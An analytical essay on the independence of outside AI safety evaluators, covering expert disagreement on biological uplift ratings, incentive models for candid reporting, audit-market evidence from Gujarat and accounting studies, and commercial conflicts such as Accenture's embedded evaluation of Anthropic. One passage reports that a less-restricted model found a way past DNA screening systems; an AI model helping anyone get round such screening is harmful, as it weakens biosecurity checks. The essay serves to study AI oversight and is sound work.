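Experts in this field can disagree widely. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. Two rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, the score for a model that offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. A developer that could hire only the third expert would have gotten a much lower estimate of the model's uplift.

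If one firm employed all three experts, they would be under some pressure to settle on one answer, because a consultancy normally gives its client a single report. The firm could still let them disagree in public. Experts at separate organisations are less likely to try to agree before they report.

A government agency that doubts a result, or a researcher who wants to challenge it, needs a second opinion from much the same experts a developer would use. If those experts all work for one firm and the developer is its client, the firm may decline the job because of the conflict of interest. An independent specialist could face the same problem, but several small firms are unlikely to all have the same clients.

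Scarcity also gives an evaluator bargaining power. If Deloitte had quit in 2025, Anthropic would have needed a new grader and probably a new rubric, and could have lost the ability to compare new models with earlier ones. Such an evaluator can insist on more time or better access to the model. It may also find it easier to report bad results, because the client can't easily replace it. But it could also charge more, or do less careful work without fear of losing the contract. The nuclear tests are an extreme example, because the government controls the information and decides how much of it Anthropic may see.

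A developer also has bargaining power over its supplier, because the supplier has few other buyers and only the developer can provide an unreleased model. If the supplier is difficult or expensive, the developer can train its own staff. Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos 5.1, when its in-house STEM fellows joined the red teaming for the first time. Graders rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory protocols and practical details. That may reflect the limits of the model, the fellows, or both, and a developer without experienced specialists would struggle to tell which.

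The experts may also stop doing this work after a purchase, as Haize's team did. Deloitte could move its biosecurity staff to federal health projects. Some specialists will leave because they don't want to work for a large company, although others may stay for the pay and job security. When a developer uses two or three chemistry experts in a round of testing, losing even one is serious.

The people who run these tests often do other work for the field. The team that proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, included staff from SecureBio and METR (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). A company that hired a few of them away would be taking people who help write the rules for reporting tests, as well as people who run the tests.

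### How much of the work can AI do?

AI already replaces human experts in some evaluations, mostly of weaker models. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests, without experts or trial participants, to assess the biological and chemical abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5 when it released the model in October 2026, because Haiku was not among the most capable models. Haiku scored below Claude Opus 5 on four tests of help with known weapons. Relying on automated tests for weaker models seems a reasonable way to save experts' time, as long as the stronger models have been examined thoroughly.

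Automated tests still depend on experts to decide what to ask and what counts as a good answer. Running an old test thousands of times reuses their knowledge, but also repeats any mistakes they made. Anthropic found such flaws in SecureBio's DNA screening test. Some of its automatic scoring may reject valid approaches, and the test may pass designs that wouldn't produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to retire it.

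Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for evaluating its strongest models. Models now do well on most clearly defined tasks, so the remaining doubts are about skills that are difficult to score automatically, such as choosing a promising approach or noticing that a plan won't work. In June 2026 Anthropic said its conclusion about the biological abilities of Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than its conclusions about earlier models. As models improve, these conclusions seem to depend more on the judgment of a small number of experts.

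An exercise with Mythos 5.1 offers some evidence on whether AI could ease the shortage of specialists. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, gave five teams 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled in using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

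For now, AI can probably increase the number of people who can run tests and take part in trials, but it does less to increase the number who can judge the results. A grader's job is mostly to catch errors. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and across the red teaming, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, likewise concluded that that model's weaknesses limited its ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

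### Who tests for biological dangers in 2026?

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outsiders for particular pieces. It assembled a panel of experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence, but did not name their employers when it reported the results. Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that works on viruses for gene therapy, supplied two tests based on unpublished biological sequences. On one of them, Dyno could compare the model with 57 people it had tested since 2018, all from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology.

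Testing AI isn't Dyno's main business. Biotechnology companies like Dyno have many skilled people and a lot of data that no model has seen, so they could relieve some of the shortage. But they know more about designing useful molecules than about how someone would make a weapon, and Anthropic treats both Dyno tests only as early indicators.

Deloitte is now named in connection with one evaluation, down from four. Anthropic still uses the long-form virology tasks that Deloitte developed with SecureBio and Signature Science, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Deloitte's staff may well be on the expert panel too. If they aren't, Deloitte's team, the best-known one to have changed owners, matters much less to Anthropic's decisions than it did in 2025, either because Anthropic found other experts or because the team moved on to other work.

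SecureBio has become more prominent. It wrote or co-wrote all three of the older biology tests that Anthropic still used for Mythos 5.1, and it tests OpenAI's models before release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer tasks were less conclusive.

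SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a later OpenAI model, which set records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. A version with fewer restrictions also found a way past certain DNA screening systems, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal in practice. OpenAI treated the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 as High capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework.

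SecureBio's work for OpenAI is closer to a second opinion than most of what outsiders do for Anthropic, because SecureBio runs its own tests and publishes its own conclusions. In the biology section for Mythos 5.1, outsiders contributed tests, grades and ratings, but Anthropic drew the overall conclusion. Anthropic has given outsiders a larger role in assessing AI research ability. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, METR (2026) wrote its own assessment, which did not cover biology, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved it.

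Anthropic continued to use expert teams and graders to evaluate Mythos 5.2 on biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted that this kind of exercise would give warning before a model crossed it.

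## Does relying on repeat clients make evaluators less candid?

SecureBio tests successive OpenAI models, and Anthropic has gone back to SecureBio, Deloitte and METR over several releases. An evaluator that finds a danger knows that the developer will read its report before deciding whom to invite next time. Its temptation to soften the findings depends on what it would lose by reporting the danger and what it would lose if someone later discovered that it had kept quiet.

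### When does it pay to report a danger?

Suppose that reporting a danger would cost an evaluator all its future business with the client, worth V. If the evaluator conceals the danger, there is a chance p that someone exposes it. It would then suffer a loss L, because other clients would leave or a court would award damages. An evaluator that cares only about money gains from reporting the danger only if

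p × L > V

In this example, a client brings in $2 million of profit a year. Later profits count for less, partly because the relationship might end, so each year's profit is worth 0.8 times the previous year's. The total is 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 and so on, or 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $10 million. The table compares two firms that each have this client and a 10% chance of exposure. The figures are invented.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
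|---|---|---|
| Future business at risk if it reports | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if someone exposes concealment | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss from concealment | $5 million | $100 million |
| Chance of exposure above which reporting pays | 20% | 1% |

Unlike the large firm, the small firm is tempted to soften its report, because it expects to lose $10 million by speaking up and $5 million by keeping quiet.

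Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a firm keeps its promises if cheating would cost it enough future profit. DeAngelo applied the idea to auditors, arguing that a firm with many clients depends less on any one of them and has more to lose from a scandal. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise calls the spread of fee income across clients the key ingredient of an auditor's private incentives. On this reasoning, an evaluator should become more candid after a large firm buys it.

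Mergers between audit firms offer a fairly direct test. Chan and Wu (2011), in *Aggregate quasi rents and auditor independence*, studied how often merged firms in China issued modified opinions, in which an auditor expresses some reservation about a company's accounts. Auditors became more independent only after mergers that increased the future profits they would put at risk by misbehaving. The more those profits grew, the more often the auditors issued modified opinions.

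A consultancy that buys an AI evaluator puts its whole business at stake only if its tax and technology clients would leave because it softened a biology evaluation, and many of them might not care. If only $50 million of its profits depend on its reputation for testing AI, it is in the same position as a small firm with that much at stake. If it also does other work for the developer, it could lose that too by reporting a danger.

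The chance of exposure may also be far below 10%. An evaluator can usually describe worrying evidence as inconclusive instead of hiding it, and experts disagree enough that bad faith would be hard to prove. With a 0.5% chance of exposure, even the large firm expects to lose only $5 million, which is less than the client is worth, so a firm's size encourages candour only when there is a reasonable chance of it being caught.

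But a developer won't necessarily drop an evaluator over one unfavorable report. If there is a 40% chance that it would, reporting costs the evaluator an average of $4 million, and even the small firm is better off reporting. Specialists in biological dangers are scarce, so the chance that a developer would drop one is probably lower still.

### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these incentives change what inspectors report comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

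From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

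The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

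Auditors often underreported pollution at the plants that stayed under the old system. They reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

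The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported pollution more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The reform changed every part of the inequality. A plant could no longer dismiss its auditor, so the auditor had no future business to protect. The repeat measurements made exposure more likely, and pay above the market rate gave auditors more to lose. Since the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did rise sharply at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

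Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

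How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that expected a severe penalty. Similarly, an honest report on an AI model may change little if the developer faces no consequences for ignoring it.

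The Gujarat experiment would be hard to repeat for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later with the same method and compare the two numbers, but two experts who judge a plan for a biological weapon may disagree even if both are honest. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, whereas a biology evaluation may have only two or three suitable suppliers.

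The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over either, because the old system in Gujarat was so corrupt that there was a lot to improve. But most auditors under that system seem to have told their clients what they wanted to hear, even though it limited how long a firm could work for one plant. Making a developer change evaluators every few years would probably not be enough to keep evaluators candid if the developer still chose the next one.

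### Do financial auditors go easy on important clients?

Research on financial auditing gives a less consistent answer. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the Big Five accounting firms in the United States, where a single client mattered much more to the local office doing the audit than to the firm as a whole. Each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationally, while the average client made up about 8% of the sales audited by its local office.

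The paper linked 6,747 companies to the 499 offices that audited them, then looked at 2,439 companies that had reported a loss or had more cash flowing out of their operations than in. Auditors can attach a "going-concern" opinion to such a company's accounts, warning that it may not survive another year. Companies that were important to their local office were more likely to receive this warning. In the wider sample, important companies also had less freedom to adjust their profits through accounting estimates.

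Reynolds and Francis attribute this caution to the damage that a failed audit of a large company could do to the auditor. Compensating investors for a 10% fall in General Motors' value would have cost more than any Big Five firm's worldwide annual revenue. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the US securities regulator, which was then considering whether to ban auditors from consulting for their audit clients.

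The result has only partly held up. Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated the analysis with newer data and the actual fees clients paid, which the original paper had estimated from sales. Auditors no longer gave higher-paying clients more going-concern warnings, and they allowed those clients more freedom to adjust profits.

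Studies of individual auditors also have conflicting results. *Client importance and audit quality*, by Chen, Li and Chi, measured audit quality in China using normally unpublished data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts. It found lower quality for clients who were more important to the partner in charge. But *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner* found that partners were more likely to issue a going-concern warning about a client who provided more of their fees.

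A change in China may help explain the disagreement. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (2010) found that from 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to their important clients. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes made the environment friendlier to investors, they were more likely to do so. The study concludes that the changes led auditors to put the costs of compromising quality ahead of the income from important clients.

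None of these studies assigned clients at random, and important clients differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Much else was changing in China at the time. Still, the inequality predicts this reversal when the threat of punishment grows and dependence on fees stays the same. AI evaluators are probably closer to the Chinese auditors of the 1990s than to the American auditors, because they face little risk of a ruinous lawsuit over a mild report.

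### What an evaluator learns by coming back

Repeat work also makes an evaluator more competent. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said that developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex and more dependent on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. An evaluator that tested the previous model already knows some of these details, so it can spend more of its limited time looking for dangers. It can also notice when the developer's explanation doesn't account for a change in a score.

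US rules require the partner who leads an audit to hand over to someone else after five years, out of concern that familiarity makes auditors less critical. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the US audit regulator to test whether this helped, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 required changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

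On average, the study found no evidence that audit quality fell the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. After a new partner took over, the audit firm worked more hours for lower fees. Hours then fell and fees rose as the partner settled in. Firms prepared for the handover by having the next partner shadow the work. Transitions were more disruptive when several members of the team were new to the client at once.

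This is good evidence that familiarity isn't a serious problem over a few years. It is weaker evidence about the influence of money, because the audit firm kept the client and the fees whichever partner was in charge. Because no partner could stay beyond five years, the study also can't show what happens over 15 years. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), reported that changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive than changing the partner and more likely to affect quality.

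A developer that changed evaluators for every model would therefore give up a lot of competence. Duflo and colleagues likewise say of their own reform that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors take a long time to learn a client's business.

### Pressures that don't come from fees

For an evaluator that takes no money from developers, V is the value of future access to their models. A non-profit may care about this access because it believes its evaluations make AI safer.

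An evaluator that relies on repeat clients can be in a weak position, as METR's early work shows. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It also says that whether METR takes on a larger auditing role depends partly on whether the companies are keen to work with it.

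METR now publishes assessments, but it still has something to lose because developers let it use their models for free, including for research unrelated to any evaluation. elizabethbarnes listed this free access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

A developer can also punish an evaluator without ending the relationship. It might offer the evaluator a shorter test next time, or ask it to test only for dangers that are unlikely to embarrass the developer. The evaluator could then report everything it found and appear fully candid, but the public would learn less. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the scope of an evaluation can change for many innocent reasons.

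An evaluator's staff can have different interests from the evaluator itself. METR competes with developers for researchers, and developers can pay more. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years might hesitate to accuse it of hiding a danger, even if the publicity would help the evaluator. Job prospects could also encourage candor, because developers hire safety researchers and may want those who have found real problems. There seems to be no good evidence on which effect is stronger.

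Confidentiality makes it harder for colleagues to correct one another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including its capabilities and which company made it. Developers would probably not share such models without these rules. But if those few researchers softened a finding, hardly anyone else at METR could notice.

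Donors can create pressure too. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator's report delayed a release, and the evaluator might worry about this even if the donor never mentions it. METR names many of its supporters, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Its list does not show which of them have invested in developers, so readers can't tell how large the conflict of interest is.

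Having many donors helps in the same way as having many clients. METR also earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which does not sell models. An organisation with one dominant funder is more exposed to that funder's influence. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, before the much larger grant of October 2026.

Some of these pressures encourage evaluators to exaggerate. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same donors often fund evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Frightening results support that campaign and get more press attention. They can even suit the developer, because a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is.

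### Do evaluators serve the developers?

Some campaigners for stricter AI laws think evaluators help developers more than the public. Their best argument holds even if everyone is honest. Developers decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and evaluators have little power to demand anything in return. The developer gets expert testing, often for free, and can name a respected outside group in its system card. Evaluators also proudly display these relationships on their websites, which makes the developer look more responsible.

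The critics also point out that evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, for example, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. People with similar training and shared friends may look for the same dangers and miss the same ones. They may also find it awkward to say that a former colleague's company should stop what it is doing. Some critics say unnamed insiders told them that an evaluator would lose its access if it voiced criticism publicly.

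The critics' deeper objection is that a company should have to prove its work won't cause a catastrophe before it goes ahead. Evaluators test one model at a time and report what they find, which leaves the developer free to continue until somebody demonstrates a danger, even though evaluators admit that their tests can't show a model is safe. The critics think a calm report from a respected evaluator makes the public less likely to demand proof of safety first.

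Leicht, who thinks evaluations are important, makes the related criticism that if evaluators publish alarming results and the developer releases the model anyway without visible harm, people will learn to ignore the next alarm. Leicht wants evaluators, or somebody else, to turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, ranging from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it.

Evaluators have answers to much of this criticism. METR has never taken money from AI companies, and it says openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. It also told the public not to treat its early pilots as audits, which an organisation that mainly wanted to flatter developers would have had little reason to do.

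Supporters of evaluation add that a law can't require companies to pass a test that nobody has invented, and developing one currently takes cooperation from the developers. They also argue that evaluators didn't create the burden of proof, since companies in most fields can sell a product until a law says otherwise. As for the shared background, a small and technical field has few experts who have never worked for a developer, which is also why financial regulators hire from banks.

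The claim that evaluations never affect anything is too strong. Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was recent and no jurisdiction made a model's release conditional on evaluation results. The law has since changed, and outside findings have sometimes supported stronger safeguards even without a legal requirement, as Deloitte's did with Claude Opus 4.

The critics' argument about power is stronger, because even evaluators with good intentions depend on access. Their point about the burden of proof is also fair, but it is mostly about what the law should require, and it would apply even to a perfectly candid evaluator.

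Leicht proposes separating the two roles. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators, just as plants no longer chose their auditors after the Gujarat reform. But the Gujarat regulator could order a plant to let the auditor in. Without a similar power over AI companies, a government-hired evaluator would still have to ask the developer for access to the model.

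## What changes when the evaluator's owner has other business with the developer?

A developer can withdraw other business as well as access. The earlier example assumed that the large firm sold the developer only evaluations, so it risked $10 million of future business by reporting a danger and expected to lose $100 million by concealing it. A consultancy or software company that buys an evaluator may already earn far more from its other business with the same developer than it would from evaluations.

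Suppose the owner's business with the developer brings in $40 million of profit a year in total. That business is worth $40 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $200 million, valued the same way as before.

| | Small specialist | Large firm selling only evaluations | Large firm with other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future business at risk if it reports | $10 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss from concealment, with a 10% chance of exposure | $5 million | $100 million | $100 million |
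| Chance of exposure above which reporting pays | 20% | 1% | 20% |

The large firm now needs the same 20% chance of exposure as the small specialist before honesty pays, so its advantage has disappeared.

If there is again only a 40% chance that the developer would end the relationship, reporting costs the owner an average of $80 million, and the owner is still better off reporting. Above 50%, the owner is better off concealing. Breaking up a large partnership would also hurt the developer, which makes the threat less believable than a threat to drop a small specialist, though the developer could instead cancel only one joint project.

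The owner could lose business over an alarming report even if the developer doesn't retaliate. If the owner makes its money by installing the developer's models for other companies, the report could put those companies off. Losing a quarter of that business would cost the owner $50 million. Paying the evaluator from a government fund wouldn't fix this, because the owner would still profit when the developer's models sell.

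### Four conflicts

An owner that also advises the developer may end up reviewing its own work. If its consultants helped design a safeguard, an evaluator who breaks that safeguard embarrasses a colleague and perhaps exposes the owner to a claim for bad advice, which can make the evaluator less candid about flaws. The evaluator may also share the consultants' assumptions and so fail to notice a flaw.

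An owner that resells the developer's models, or builds products on them, wants customers to trust those models. This gives it a reason to prefer mild reports, which gets stronger as it trains more staff and signs more contracts.

An owner that sells remedies has the opposite incentive. CrowdStrike sells protection for companies' AI systems, so a frightening result from Dreadnode, which it has agreed to buy, could help its sales. Exaggeration is also hard to expose, because if a customer buys the protection and no attack follows, the warning looks justified whether or not there was much danger. The same owner can resell a model and sell protection for it, and it isn't obvious which interest would have more influence. Such an owner might prefer a report that describes serious problems and presents the owner's product as the solution.

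The last conflict arises when the owner is also a developer. The evaluator then has a reason to test the owner's models leniently and other developers' models harshly. Rivals can see this, and they also won't want to give a competitor's staff access to an unreleased model. So the evaluator may lose the chance to test rivals' models, even if its staff are honest.

### Accenture evaluates Anthropic

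On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its frontier models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes evaluating and red teaming models, testing safeguards, and assessing alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). It doesn't mention biological or cyber dangers separately. Faculty, which Accenture had finished buying six months earlier, leads the work.

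Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This could make an evaluation much broader than a test of a finished model. It also gives the evaluators many more chances to find something that would embarrass Anthropic, so their independence matters more than it would for a one-week test.

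Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will fund the work directly, using the client-pays model as a stopgap, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet.

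It also said that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find. In October, Anthropic announced that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would publish the results of its risk assessments. Accenture has a stronger financial reason than METR to soften its findings. Readers who saw only Anthropic's summary of those findings would struggle to tell how candid Accenture had been.

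The other business between the two companies is large. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's largest ever deployment. The companies also planned joint products for banks, healthcare and government, and a jointly funded centre inside Accenture to design more of them.

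Accenture and Anthropic's first joint product helps heads of technology adopt Claude Code and includes a method for measuring how much the tool improves productivity. So Accenture was already assessing an Anthropic product that it earned money from, though its customers for this service presumably know that Accenture wants the project to go ahead.

Accenture therefore has the reseller's conflict. It may also have the adviser's conflict, if Faculty tests safeguards that Accenture staff helped design for a joint product, but there is no public evidence that Accenture has advised Anthropic on the safeguards for its frontier models. Accenture also sells advice on governing AI, so it could gain from some alarming results.

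Anthropic could easily become Faculty's most important client while contributing very little of Accenture's revenue. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year if the company spreads it evenly and most of it goes to Accenture. That would be around 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Faculty had only about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, and $200 million is $500,000 for each of them. Reynolds and Francis found the same mismatch in auditing, where a client could be small for a national accounting firm but large for the local office that did the audit.

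Faculty's management also overlaps with Accenture's. When Accenture announced the purchase, it said Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would also become Accenture's chief technology officer. The head of the evaluation business would then share responsibility for the technology the whole group uses and sells. It would help to know who decides the evaluators' pay and promotions, and whether the people who sell Claude have any say in those decisions.

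Accenture and Anthropic also compete. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sends Anthropic's engineers into mid-size businesses and competes directly with the big consultancies. Accenture might welcome a report that slowed this competitor down, but it also needs Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

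Accenture can also sell other models. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If customers lost confidence in Claude, Accenture could offer to install OpenAI's models instead, so it would lose less by reporting a danger. But Anthropic could then reasonably ask whether Accenture's partnership with OpenAI had influenced an unfavourable report.

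### Does Accenture count as independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, if Anthropic's share of its revenue is anything like 0.3%. The operational test is harder to pass when tens of thousands of Accenture's developers write code with Claude. They could switch to another tool with some disruption, so whether Accenture passes depends on how much disruption counts as dependence.

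The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on the same day as the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation organisations. They want developers to use only embedded evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business" with those developers. On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet this condition.

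The signatories also want developers to embed several organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If METR and Accenture examined the same question and METR's answer was consistently more worrying, readers would have some evidence about how candid Accenture was. They would learn much less if each organisation studied a different danger.

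The Forum's members aren't neutral judges of who should get this work. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Page Hedley, for example, runs the member organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some members would also face less competition if developers stopped hiring large consultancies. Both are reasons to examine the proposed rule carefully, but they don't reduce Accenture's commercial interest.

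### Deloitte's alliance with Anthropic

Deloitte is in a similar position. In *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*, Anthropic announced what was then its largest enterprise deployment and plans to certify 15,000 Deloitte professionals on Claude. The two companies are also building products for regulated industries that combine Claude with Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework. Deloitte is putting its name behind Claude's trustworthiness, so if its biosecurity team reported that a Claude model was dangerous, it would be awkward for the people selling those products.

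The announcement came in October 2025, five months after the release of Claude Opus 4. Deloitte's warning about Opus 4 is the best example so far of an acquired evaluator reporting an unwelcome result. Deloitte already had some kind of alliance with Anthropic at the time, since the companies described the October deal as an expansion, but it had less to lose in May than it does now. The warning shows that a large owner can tolerate candour, but it is weaker evidence of what happens once hundreds of thousands of the owner's staff use the developer's product.

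There is also no good way to compare Deloitte's work before and after, because its named role in Anthropic's biology evaluations has shrunk so much.

### When the owner is a rival developer

Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how quickly customers can react. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale mostly supplied human-labelled data for training models, but it also ran evaluations. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as its first approved outside evaluator.

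Within days of Meta's investment in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Meta's rivals worried that it could learn what they were working on from the data they ordered. Meta's shares carried no votes and Scale promised to protect its customers' information, but this evidently didn't reassure Google.

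OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had begun winding down the relationship months before the deal. So the best evidence that the deal itself drove customers away comes from Google. Even so, a minority stake without voting rights was enough to put a $200 million contract in doubt.

Google could leave because many other companies sell labelled data. A developer that lost its biology evaluator would have far fewer alternatives. Suppose three developers use the same specialist and one of them buys it. The specialist's staff become the buyer's employees, so the buyer no longer has an outside evaluator. The other two must either show their unreleased models to a competitor or find another evaluator, who may be less skilled. One purchase could therefore weaken the testing of all three companies' models, even if everyone involved remained as honest as before.

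OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is a milder case because rivals can run the free version of its tools themselves, without handing over an unreleased model. The conflict arises when businesses use such tools to compare how easily models can be tricked, because Promptfoo's staff decide which attacks to include and how to score the answers. They could favour OpenAI's models without saying anything false, by being slow to add the attacks that work best against those models.

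Promptfoo's open-source code offers some protection, since outsiders can read the tests, add their own or start a separate version. There don't appear to be public reports of customers leaving over the sale, but that is weak evidence of satisfaction, because a company can stop using free software without telling anyone.

AEF-1 deals with part of this problem. Bak-Coleman points out that it requires evaluators to disclose if they are owned by a competitor of the company they are testing, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Google would have learned nothing new about Meta and Scale from such a disclosure. Disclosure is more useful to readers of a published evaluation, who might not know who owns the evaluator.

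### Enron and its auditor

Financial auditors have faced these conflicts for much longer. The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Some of that other work was closely related to the fraud. Enron used partnerships known as LJM and Chewco to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. A special committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its audit fees. Andersen then approved accounts that depended on those transactions.

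Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001, its partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron, noted that the fees might grow to $100 million a year, and decided to stay. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, Andersen removed him from work on Enron after Enron complained.

Enron's $52 million was less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3 billion in 2001. The scandal destroyed the whole firm, which had 85,000 employees. Those stakes alone should have made Andersen strict. But the partners in Houston, whose careers depended heavily on Enron, made many of the decisions, and they may also have thought exposure very unlikely. An AI evaluator's owner could easily make the same mistake if the people managing the developer's account have more influence than those who worry about the firm's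 reputation.

Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business, though it had no part in the Enron audit. It split from Andersen in 2000 after years of argument about money. By then Andersen had built up another consulting business, which is how it earned so much from Enron outside the audit.

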